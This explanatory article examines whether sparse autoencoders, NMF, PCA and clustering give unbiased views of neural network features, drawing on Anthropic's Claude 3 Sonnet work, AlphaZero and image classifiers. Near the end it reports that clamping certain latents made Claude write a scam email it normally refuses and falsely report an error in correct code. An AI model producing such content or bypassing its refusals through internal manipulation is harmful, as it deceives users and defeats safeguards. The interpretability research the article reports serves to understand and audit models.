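# Are learned decompositions of neural network activations unbiased?

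## What an unbiased decomposition would be

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights without anyone writing the rules it follows, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights compute. They often start by breaking the network's internal activity into simpler parts. Algorithms such as matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders learn these parts from the activity alone, without a list of human concepts to look for. Researchers often take the result as a view of the network's own concepts, free of the preconceptions of whoever ran the algorithm.

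Bias here means a distortion of a finding about the network, not social prejudice in a model's answers or the bias of a statistical estimator. A decomposition is biased if it shows parts that the network does not have, if it misses or merges parts that the network does have, or if its parts have the wrong labels.

### Activations, directions and probes

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers for each input, called its activation. In a language model, a layer produces one such vector for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Each number in the vector corresponds to one unit of the layer, often called a neuron. A layer with 512 neurons produces vectors with 512 entries, and you can picture each vector as an arrow in a 512-dimensional space.

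Properties of the input often correspond to directions in that space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known example from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found it.

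In some layers, the axes of activation space, one per neuron, have no special meaning, although they are the obvious directions to inspect. Elhage and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which every activation is multiplied by an invertible matrix M and the weights that come next are multiplied by M⁻¹. The network still computes the same function, though every entry of every activation may have changed. The axes do have a special status in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each entry separately, but many neurons in those layers are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that look unrelated to an observer. Researchers therefore need another way to find the directions that matter.

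One way to find a direction for a concept is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts the concept from activations. Suppose the concept is "this sentence is in French". The researcher labels sentences as French or not, runs the network on them and stores the activations. Then she fits a simple model, usually a linear one that computes w · x + b from an activation x and predicts "French" when the result is positive. If the predictions are accurate on new sentences, the vector w is a direction for French.

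The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) discusses two weaknesses of probes. A successful probe shows only a correlation, because the network may never use the information that the probe finds in the activation. The more serious weakness for the question of bias is that someone has to think of the concept, define it precisely and find examples of it, so probing "can only identify concepts that we were already looking for". Even Contrast-Consistent Search, a partly unsupervised relative of the probe that looks for a direction separating true statements from false ones without labels, needs data with clear positive and negative cases.

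### Letting the concepts come from the network

Sharkey and colleagues sort interpretability research by what the researcher fixes first. Concept-based work starts from a set of concepts and "identifies network components for given roles". Its standard tool is the probe. Reverse engineering first splits the network into components and then "identifies the roles of network components".

They argue for reverse engineering because networks may not use our categories. They cite a small network that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number, the way hours add on a clock. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network learned a method built from Fourier transforms, that is, from waves of different frequencies. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, and it is hard to imagine anyone writing labels for it in advance.

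The AI company Anthropic did much to put this idea into practice. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed a layer of a very small language model into thousands of parts and found one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this part was active. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and they write that the Arabic part "would be effectively invisible if we only analyzed the model in terms of neurons". They also trained a second model from a different random start, decomposed it in the same way, and found a part that closely matched the Arabic one, with a correlation of 0.91.

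That is good evidence that the method can find something real which nobody had labelled beforehand, though Bricken and colleagues admit that they chose the example because it was easy to check. They call themselves agnostic about whether models truly consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, but add that such matches suggest "features have some existence beyond individual models". Sharkey and colleagues recall a more ambitious early hope in the field, that such methods would be capable of "identifying the fundamental units of computation in neural networks".

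### Why something has to choose the parts

Most of these methods share one form. Stack n activations as the rows of a matrix X, with d columns, one per neuron. A decomposition rewrites X as a product of two matrices:

X ≈ ZD

Each of the m rows of D is a direction in activation space, called an atom, and the atoms together make up the dictionary. Each row of Z gives the amount of each atom in one activation, so an activation x is approximately z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m. The algorithm must find both Z and D from X.

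Left like that, the problem has no single answer. Take any invertible m × m matrix R. Then

(ZR)(R⁻¹D) = Z(RR⁻¹)D = ZD

and the codes ZR with the atoms R⁻¹D rebuild X exactly as well as Z with D. The new atoms are mixtures of the old ones and may mean something quite different. Two neurons are enough to see it. Let the atoms be a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). The activation (3, 0) is then three units of a and none of b. Now let R have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The atom a turns into (1, −1), b stays as it was, and the same activation is three units of each. Does this input contain one thing or two? No amount of data about how well the sums fit will tell.

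So every method adds a constraint. Principal component analysis requires atoms at right angles, each capturing as much of the remaining variation as possible. Non-negative matrix factorization forbids negative numbers in both matrices. Sparse methods push most entries of Z to zero. In the example, this constraint favors the original pair, because its code (3, 0) has one non-zero entry while (3, 3) has two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, explains more generally that if each input uses only a few atoms, most rotations of the dictionary make the codes less sparse, so only a few of the many dictionaries that fit the data keep them sparse.

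The order of the atoms remains free, as does their scale unless a convention fixes it, but this freedom is harmless. Some theorems give conditions under which sparsity determines everything else, a property called identifiability. Zhao says it is an open question which assumptions would make these theorems apply to dictionaries learned from a real network, and warns against reading a learned dictionary as "the" unique basis of features.

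The constraint builds in an assumption about what a concept looks like, even when the procedure has no list of concepts. Training a network doesn't guarantee that its concepts are orthogonal, non-negative or rare. The form X ≈ ZD also assumes that the parts are directions and combine by addition. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes the weak hypothesis that some or many features are directions from the strong hypothesis that all or nearly all of them are. The essay describes the weak hypothesis as well supported and the strong one as speculative. Sharkey and colleagues cite work that found the strong hypothesis false for some models. If a network represents something in another format, a dictionary of directions will either miss it or split it into pieces.

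### Superposition, and dictionaries wider than the layer

Another choice is how many atoms to allow. Principal component analysis can return at most d, because a d-dimensional space has at most d directions at right angles to each other. That would be enough if a network had at most one feature per neuron.

The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, along overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues tested whether this can happen by training tiny networks on artificial data built from known features. One network was trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five were usually present, it represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent from most inputs, it represented more than two, at angles other than 90 degrees.

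Representing five features in two dimensions produces false readings. If their directions are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, at strength 1, the activation's projection onto each neighbouring direction is cos 72° ≈ 0.31, although neither neighbouring feature is present. Its projection onto each of the other two is cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Setting negative values to zero removes the −0.81s, and subtracting a small constant first also removes the 0.31s, with some loss of accuracy. When several features are active at once, the false readings add up, so the arrangement is worthwhile only when features are rarely active.

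If large networks also use superposition to represent more features than a layer has neurons, a dictionary needs more atoms than neurons, and the ambiguity gets worse. With more atoms (m) than neurons (d), even a fixed dictionary allows infinitely many codes for the same activation, because there are more unknowns than equations. Only requiring the codes to be sparse makes the search feasible. The arguments for sparsity and for wide dictionaries therefore depend on each other, and both rest on the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in toy networks. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the hypothesis is fundamentally valid for real networks or merely useful to assume.

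### How a sparse autoencoder works

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is currently the most widely used way to learn such a dictionary. It is a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of a 512-neuron layer and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms.

1. Run the network on a large body of text and store the activation x for each token. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations.
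2. Encode x into a code f with m entries, by f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c). The matrix W has one row per entry of the code, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the code, together with its atom, is a latent, and the latent is active when its entry is above zero.
3. Decode f by adding up the atoms: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m.
4. Compute the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_m), with every atom held at length one. The squared term measures how badly the sum misses the activation. The other term, the sparsity penalty, charges for activity.
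5. Starting from random values, adjust W, the offsets and the atoms so as to lower the loss, and repeat over the stored activations.

If the atoms could have any length, training could shrink the penalty by making the code tiny and the atoms huge. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which applied SAEs to Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet, prevents this by multiplying each term of the penalty by the length of the corresponding atom.

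The penalty weight λ also shrinks the latents. Take an activation that consists of a single atom at strength s. The best code minimises (s − f)² + λf, which gives f = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. Every latent is therefore slightly too weak, and anything fainter than λ/2 disappears from the decomposition. Another common design, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage, but the researcher now decides how many latents each token may have, and that limit is the same for every token.

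Researchers have no measurement that determines the right λ, k or m. Templeton and colleagues write that they "lack a gold-standard method" for judging a dictionary, and that other penalty values might work better. Bricken and colleagues looked for a purely numerical criterion but found that it did not track what they considered interpretable, so they relied on several signs, including the question "Do the features seem interpretable?" This is a sensible way to build a useful tool, but it means that people chose among the runs with human concepts in mind.

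Bricken and colleagues made a similar judgement when they chose an algorithm. They passed over more powerful dictionary learning methods partly because these might recover features that the network itself cannot read from its activations. An SAE is about as powerful as a layer of the network, so this problem is less likely, but it is still possible because the loss depends only on the activations and not on what the network does with them. They point out that a latent could in theory reflect a pattern in the text without playing any part in the network's computation. To rule this out for the Arabic latent, they switched it off and found that the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters.

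### Three meanings of "unbiased"

"Unbiased" can mean that a decomposition was made without a list of concepts. An SAE is unbiased in this sense because its training uses no labels. The word can also mean that the result is stable, so that a different method, dictionary size, body of text or random seed (the number that fixes the starting values) would have produced the same atoms. Or it can mean that the names are accurate, so that a latent called "Arabic script" responds to Arabic script and not to something that overlaps with it.

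Working without a list does not guarantee stability or correct names. An example from *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, with some arithmetic added, shows this. Suppose a network looks at coloured shapes and represents each one as the sum of a colour direction (red, blue or green) and a shape direction (circle, triangle or square), so there are six directions and nine kinds of picture. An SAE with six latents can rebuild every picture from one colour latent and one shape latent. An SAE with nine may instead learn a latent for each combination, such as red circles or red triangles.

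The essay mentions this as a possibility, but the sparsity penalty favours it. If the six directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, an exact code for a red circle using separate atoms needs 1 unit of red and 1 of circle, so the penalty applies to a total of 2. A single atom in the red-circle direction needs only √2 ≈ 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, so the loss is lower for the dictionary with the combined atom, even though that dictionary does not represent colour and shape separately as the network does.

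The decomposition also depends on other arbitrary choices, such as the number of latents, the random seed and the dataset. An SAE with seven latents can keep the six and add one for a single combination. If all nine combinations are equally common, the loss is the same whichever it adds, so the random seed determines which one. The pictures could also be changed so that everything red is a circle and every circle is red. Zhao notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together, so "red" and "circle" may well come out as one atom, even though the network has a direction for each.

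Even when the atoms are right, researchers can give them the wrong names. They usually name a latent by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and writing down what those inputs have in common. Sharkey and colleagues note that this procedure "relies on human prior beliefs". Suppose the strongest examples for the red-circle latent are all photographs of tomatoes. The researcher would name it "tomato", even though it also responds to brake lights, buttons and the flag of Japan. Some latents may not have a good name based on their inputs. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the hypothetical example of a latent that works like the counter in a computer program's loop, keeping track of a step in the calculation and corresponding to nothing in the input.

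The tomato example is invented, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online response to the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, makes a similar objection to the name of that work's best-known latent, "Golden Gate Bridge". The name fits when the latent is very strongly active, but by the commenter's rough reading of Anthropic's graph, that is less than a tenth of the times it is active.

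## Image classifiers and AlphaZero factored in three ways

Researchers looked for ways to avoid needing a list of concepts several years before sparse autoencoders became the usual tool. Most of them worked on image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into classes such as "zebra" or "police van". Many of these networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Other methods have largely replaced the ones these researchers used, but the older methods are simple enough to show exactly how a constraint shapes the result.

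### Concept vectors from chosen photographs

The new methods were a reaction to an earlier one that needed a list of concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this earlier method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Suppose a user wants to know whether a classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. She collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear probe to distinguish the classifier's activations on the two sets. The probe's direction v is the concept vector for "striped".

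TCAV adds a test of whether this direction affects the output. For each zebra photograph, with activation x, it computes

S = ∇h(x) · v

where h(x) is the network's score for "zebra". If S is positive, a small step in the striped direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.

Any set of photographs, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, against different random photographs and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removes meaningless vectors, but the remaining ones can still reflect whatever else the chosen photographs have in common. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which they connect with ties and suits, so the vector seems to be at least partly about office clothes.

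### Clustering pieces of photographs

Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, was also one of the authors of its best-known successor. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, complained that with methods like TCAV "humans might fail to choose the right concepts to query". Their algorithm, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), finds its own examples:

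1. Take 50 photographs of one class and cut each into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch textures, parts of objects and whole objects.
2. Resize every segment to fill the network's input and store its activation at one layer.
3. Group the activations by k-means clustering and drop the segments that lie far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Rank the clusters by their TCAV scores.

K-means chooses k points, called centroids, to minimize the total squared distance from each activation to its nearest centroid. In the form X ≈ ZD, the centroids are the atoms in D, and each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Every input is therefore represented by exactly one atom, always at the same strength.

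Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on the Inception-V3 classifier, using 100 ImageNet classes. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. When they checked 50 training photographs of basketball, 48 contained a jersey. TCAV would have tested for jerseys only if someone had thought of them first. Removing the five most important concepts from photographs made the network misclassify more than 80% of those it had previously classified correctly.

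People found the clusters easy to recognise. When thirty participants picked the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ACE removes outliers to make its clusters coherent. If grass appears in only one photograph of a police van, ACE discards it as unrelated to the class. It could also discard a rare concept that the network does use. Participants agreed less about what to call the clusters. When they described a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

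### Factoring without negative numbers

A year before ACE, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) used a different method to factor activations from GoogLeNet, another image classifier, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. GoogLeNet computes activations at every position in an image, so a single photograph gives a matrix X with a row for each position and a column for each neuron type. They split this matrix into a small number of groups using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which minimises the reconstruction error ‖X − ZD‖² while allowing no negative numbers in Z or D, so an atom can add to an activation but can't cancel part of another atom.

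"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" factored GoogLeNet's activations into groups with no negative values, a constraint that fits the network because its activations are never negative either. The researchers also found that the groups "seem more independent and semantically meaningful" than those they got without the constraint, although they reconstruct the activations less accurately. They therefore chose the constraint partly because people liked the results. They openly stated that their purpose was to give users a picture of the network with few enough parts to take in. A user more interested in what would change the output could factor gradients instead of activations and get different groups. The groups were also specific to one photograph and had to be recomputed for the next.

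*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses NMF to find concepts shared by many photographs. It takes random crops from images that a network assigns to a class, averages the activations over the positions in each crop, and factors the averages. Because of the averaging, grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as the same concept.

In one of their examples, a classifier labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The researchers called the two most influential concepts "dirt" and "ski pants". People clearing snow tend to wear ski pants, and the astronaut's trousers apparently looked similar enough. Someone listing concepts to test for shovels probably wouldn't include ski pants.

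Fel, Picard and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's explanations help people predict what a classifier will do with new images. For a classifier that separated huskies from wolves, participants were right about 94% of the time on average with CRAFT's explanations, 71% with ACE's and 62% with none. For a classifier that separated two species of fox, they were right 52% of the time with CRAFT's explanations and 60% with none. The first result is good evidence that CRAFT's concepts correspond to something real in that network. But a method scores better on this kind of test when people recognise its concepts, and the test can't detect anything the decomposition left out.

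The researcher's judgement enters CRAFT in a few places. Fel, Picard and colleagues point out that the choice of layer "will critically affect the concepts that are identified", because later layers blend concepts together. When a concept is hard to understand, they take the 10% of crops that show it most strongly and factor those again at an earlier layer. This is a reasonable way to look for detail, but it means that whether a concept gets split depends on whether a person understands it. Nobody lists the concepts, but ACE and CRAFT both work on one class at a time, so the classes chosen by the makers of ImageNet determine which activations the algorithm factors together.

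### Two concepts in two dimensions

Other researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which requires atoms to be at right angles to each other. A small example with known true concepts shows what each of the three constraints does.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts along the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), which are unit vectors at 0° and 53.1°. Each input shows exactly one of the concepts at strength 1, so every activation equals either a or b.

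Take PCA first, in the version that doesn't subtract the average activation beforehand. Its first axis is the direction u for which the average of (u · x)² is largest. If a share p of the inputs shows a, this average equals uᵀMu, where M = p·aaᵀ + (1 − p)·bbᵀ. With equal frequencies,

M = [0.68, 0.24; 0.24, 0.32]

and the angle θ of the best direction satisfies tan 2θ = (2 × 0.24) / (0.68 − 0.32) = 4/3. This gives θ = 26.6°, exactly halfway between the concepts. The other axis has to be at right angles, at 116.6°. Neither axis is a concept, though together they rebuild every activation perfectly.

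Now let 90% of the inputs show a. Then

M = [0.936, 0.048; 0.048, 0.064]

and tan 2θ = 0.096 / 0.872 ≈ 0.11, so the first axis moves to 3.1°. It now nearly matches a, while the other axis, at 93.1°, is 40° away from b. The network and its concepts are the same as before, and only the collection of inputs has changed. Subtracting the average first would make the answer independent of the mix, but no better. The first axis would then always lie along b − a = (−0.4, 0.8), which is the contrast between the two concepts.

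NMF can rebuild the data exactly from a and b. It can also do so from (1, 0) and (0, 1), because b = 0.6·(1, 0) + 0.8·(0, 1) and neither coefficient is negative. With the second pair, a researcher would conclude that an input showing only b contains two things. The second atom can lie anywhere between 53.1° and 90° and the reconstruction will still be exact. Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that such decompositions are generally not unique. The usual algorithm improves Z and D in turn until it reaches a local minimum, so the solution can depend on the starting values.

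K-means with two clusters finds a and b, whatever their mix in the data, because these data happen to satisfy its constraint of one atom per input. It cannot represent an input that shows both concepts, a + b = (1.6, 0.8). That point lies at distance 1 from both centroids, so k-means must assign it to one and lose the other concept. A researcher could add a third cluster and include many such inputs, but the new atom would then stand for "a and b together", much like the red-circle latent in the earlier example of coloured shapes.

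### The three constraints on real networks

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that all these methods solve the same rebuilding problem under different constraints. They compared the methods on the image classifiers EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2. They factored the second-to-last layer's activations separately for ten ImageNet classes, with 16,000 images each, and averaged the results. In the table, lower is better for both rebuilding error and instability (how much the atoms change between subsets of the images).

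| Measure | Network | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Rebuilding error | ResNet50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Rebuilding error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Share of zeros in the codes | EfficientNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Share of zeros in the codes | ResNet50 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Share of zeros in the codes | MobileNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
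| Instability | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Instability | ResNet50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Instability | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The reconstruction errors and the shares of zeros mostly follow from the methods' constraints. No method with the same number of atoms can reconstruct the activations with less squared error than PCA, and k-means must leave all entries but one at zero. A share of 0.95 is consistent with 20 atoms, one of them in use. Every method's error is more than half the size of the activations, and the lowest is 0.54.

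The instability figures are more directly relevant to bias. Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured instability by running each method on several subsets of 1,000 images, matching up the resulting atoms and comparing their directions. PCA's atoms changed far more than those of the other methods, plausibly because when two axes capture nearly the same amount of variation, a slightly different sample can rotate them a long way.

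Fel, Boutin and colleagues prefer NMF as a compromise because it reconstructs almost as well as PCA and is much more stable. That makes it a sensible choice for a tool, but the results don't show that NMF's atoms are the network's concepts, because nobody knows the true concepts of these classifiers. K-means has the most stable atoms, but it also has the largest errors and can't represent a picture with two concepts in it. The subsets also came from the same class each time, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a different kind of image.

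As with SAEs, none of these constraints ensures that the network uses a given atom. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of photographs of St Bernard dogs, where grass may matter for rebuilding the activations but not for recognising the breed. ACE and CRAFT therefore estimate the importance of their atoms in a separate step.

### Chess factors without chess labels

Image classifiers learn from categories people chose, so finding human concepts in them isn't very surprising. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) investigated whether its network had still learned human chess concepts.

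The researchers began with a list of chess concepts, many of them from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose evaluation function scores material, king safety, threats and so on. Probes could predict many of these concepts from AlphaZero's activations. A probe on the later layers of the trained network explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score between positions.

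McGrath and colleagues thought that relying on probes alone risked "overlooking anything we have not included in our concept set" and could bias their understanding of the network towards the concepts in that set. They added NMF, a learned decomposition, because it would let the structure of the activations "reveal itself, instead of imposing our assumptions on it".

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block produces a vector of 256 non-negative numbers for each of the 64 squares on the board. McGrath and colleagues took 10,000 positions, treated each square of each position as one row of X, and factored each block into 36 atoms, which they call factors, for a total of 720. To interpret a factor, they drew its strength on each square of the board for a random sample of 50 positions.

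Some factors were easy to interpret. Two tracked the diagonal moves available to the player and the opponent, and in the first layer they covered only moves of up to three squares. This makes sense because each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to work out a long move. A factor in the third layer counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another appeared to mark good moves for the current player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

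The researchers couldn't explain most of the factors in AlphaZero's later layers. They suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the vector for a square may no longer be about that square, or that a factor may be too complex to understand without tracing it back to earlier layers. The first two possibilities concern assumptions they had imposed themselves. The researchers also warn that even the readable factors need a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input, before anyone can treat an interpretation as definitive.

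All the factors they named correspond to things chess players already talk about, though the network may also have other concepts. A person looking at shaded squares can recognise a diagonal move, but an idea no player has ever had would probably look like noise and end up among the unexplained factors. A later project, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched for such ideas and had four grandmasters study them.

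McGrath and colleagues also tried a simpler method without labels, which gave a clear example of bias from the data. They measured how strongly each neuron's activity varied with the presence of each piece on each square, over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One neuron in the first layer receives information only from the nine squares around e4, yet its activity varied with the presence of rooks on a1 and a8, in the far corners of the board. The pattern it detects occurs mainly in certain openings, before the rooks have moved. Because of the architecture, we know the neuron can't be detecting the rooks themselves, but this check wouldn't work in a later layer, where every neuron can receive information from the whole board.

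Probing for a list of human concepts led McGrath and colleagues to a discovery that wasn't on the list. They looked at the positions where their probe was furthest from Stockfish's score. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. They attributed this to how the two programs search. Stockfish automatically looks further ahead during an exchange of pieces, so its evaluation function doesn't need to include the coming capture, while AlphaZero's network does.

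### From NMF to sparse autoencoders

Most of this work now uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), especially in language models. Fel, Boutin and colleagues listed them in 2023 as a fourth set of constraints on the same problem, although their table of results covers only the older three. An SAE keeps NMF's rule that the codes can't be negative but lets the atoms contain negative numbers, so it also works in layers where activations can have either sign. It learns one large dictionary for all inputs instead of a few atoms for each image or class. It encodes a new activation in a single pass through a small network, while NMF has to solve a new optimisation problem each time.

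Requiring sparsity also resolves the ambiguity in the two-concept example. With atoms of length one, the true pair gives b a code of 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) give it a code that sums to 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so the sparsity penalty selects the true pair. This works because each input shows only one concept. When concepts regularly occur together, as in the pictures of coloured shapes, the same penalty can favour atoms that combine them. SAE designs also differ in how they constrain the codes.

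NMF is still used. Goodfire, an interpretability company, uses it in *painting with concepts* to group an image's many features into larger units, so that a user can move the flowers in a picture or make the grass taller. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied to language models a relaxed version that requires only one of the two matrices to be non-negative. A later version of their paper, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, reports that the resulting directions steer the output of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than those from SAEs. If that result holds up, the field's current preference for SAEs rests on habit as well as evidence. However, steering tests whether a direction has the intended effect on a model, and two quite different dictionaries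 could both pass.

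## Millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet

Much of the case for SAEs comes from two studies by Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a one-layer language model in October 2023, and about eight months later Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues expect the main benefit of SAEs to be finding abstractions that "we may not have thought to specify in advance".

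In the one-layer model, for example, a dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, which is a way of writing any computer file as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three. One responded more to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings on which it was most active and found that they contained ordinary text. Probably no one would have labelled data to train a probe to detect base64-encoded text.

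### Do the latents belong to the model?

An SAE learns only from activations, which depend on both the text and what the model does with it. Bricken and colleagues therefore checked whether their latents reflected the model or were artefacts of the data or the method.

They also used the second model, in which they had found a match for the Arabic latent, to compare the two dictionaries as a whole. They matched each latent in the first dictionary to the latent in the second with the most similar activity. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the two models' neurons matched in the same way. The comparison somewhat favours the latents, since each had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512. It also can't detect a bias that both runs share. The two SAEs were trained with the same loss function, so any distortion from the sparsity penalty would probably appear in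 both. Bricken and colleagues concede that the latents may come from the dictionary learning process, though if so "in some consistent way".

Bricken and colleagues also shuffled the entries of each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or a full stop, and they couldn't make much sense of the others. This suggests that training gives the activations structure that the text alone does not. But the automated interpretation score, which measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where it is active, had a higher median for the shuffled model than for the trained one. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the single-token latents, which are trivial to describe. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects anything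 the network has learned.

The latents' effects on the output are better evidence, because the SAE's training never uses the output. The researchers gave a language model a latent's description and asked it which tokens the latent makes more likely. Its answers were right 74% of the time on average for latents from the trained model, and close to the chance level of 50% for latents from the shuffled one.

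Bricken and colleagues left 460 of the 4,096 latents out of their overall analysis. Of these, 168 were never active in a sample of 100 million tokens, and 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers could interpret almost none of the very rare latents and regard them as artefacts of the SAE's training. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comments appear alongside the paper, replicated the work on a different one-layer model and found that more than half of his latents were of this rare kind. Almost all of them had nearly the same encoder direction, which also appeared with other random seeds. He took this as a sign that the direction was a real property of the model, though he couldn't interpret it either. Researchers who discard latents they can't interpret may therefore be leaving out part of the network.

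### The Golden Gate Bridge and other examples

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on residual stream activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The residual stream is a running total that each layer adds its output to and later layers read from. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, which is about 0.03% of the smallest dictionary and less than 0.001% of the largest. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

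The Golden Gate Bridge latent comes from the largest dictionary. To check how specific it was, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 examples that activated it matched its description. The examples with the strongest activity all matched closely. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks also activated it, but more weakly. The latent was active on photographs of the bridge too, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers gave Claude 3 Sonnet the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages, this latent had the highest average activity every time. A latent for the English words alone wouldn't respond to photographs or other languages, so the name seems right at high activity.

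It is harder to test whether a latent is active every time its concept appears. Templeton and colleagues say they have no rigorous way to do this at scale, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept "in an unbiased fashion". In the one-layer model, the Arabic latent was inactive on several examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where another latent was active instead.

To test whether the bridge latent affects Claude's behaviour, Templeton and colleagues fixed it at ten times its highest recorded value. Claude then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. With other latents, the same technique made Claude write a scam email it would normally refuse to write, or report an error in correct code. These experiments show that the directions have the expected effects, but under conditions that don't occur naturally, since interesting results usually required values outside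 the observed range. Values around 100 times the maximum typically produced nonsense.

Switching off a latent that is already active is a more natural test than steering. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off each active latent in turn. The five that contributed most to the correct answer, Sacramento, stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, Bryant's team. When the correct completion was instead the team's biggest rival, the latents for Bryant and the Lakers still mattered, but the one for California had little effect. These are the intermediate steps one would expect in each case, so this is stronger evidence than the steering. However, they call the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and with some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

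*Scaling Monosemanticity* also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and the latents scored clearly higher on automated interpretation. This shows that the readable latents aren't just rare exceptions. However, the results from the shuffled model show that such scores can be high for uninteresting reasons.

### Human decisions in the Claude study

Nobody gave these SAEs a list of concepts, but the researchers made choices at every stage that could affect what they found.

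| Decision | What Templeton and colleagues chose | Possible effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | The middle, partly because they expected abstract features there | Features that exist only in earlier or later layers are missing |
| Loss | Squared error plus a sparsity penalty with a weight of 5 | A different penalty could give different latents |
| Width | About 1, 4 and 34 million latents | Smaller dictionaries omit rarer concepts and finer distinctions |
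| Training text | Text similar to Claude's pretraining data, without images or chats in Claude's own format | Concepts specific to Claude's role as an assistant may be missing |
| Examples for inspection | Public text collections and hand-picked images | Labels can reflect only what these examples contain |
| Latents to present in detail | Ones with straightforward interpretations | Readers see latents that are clearer than a typical one |
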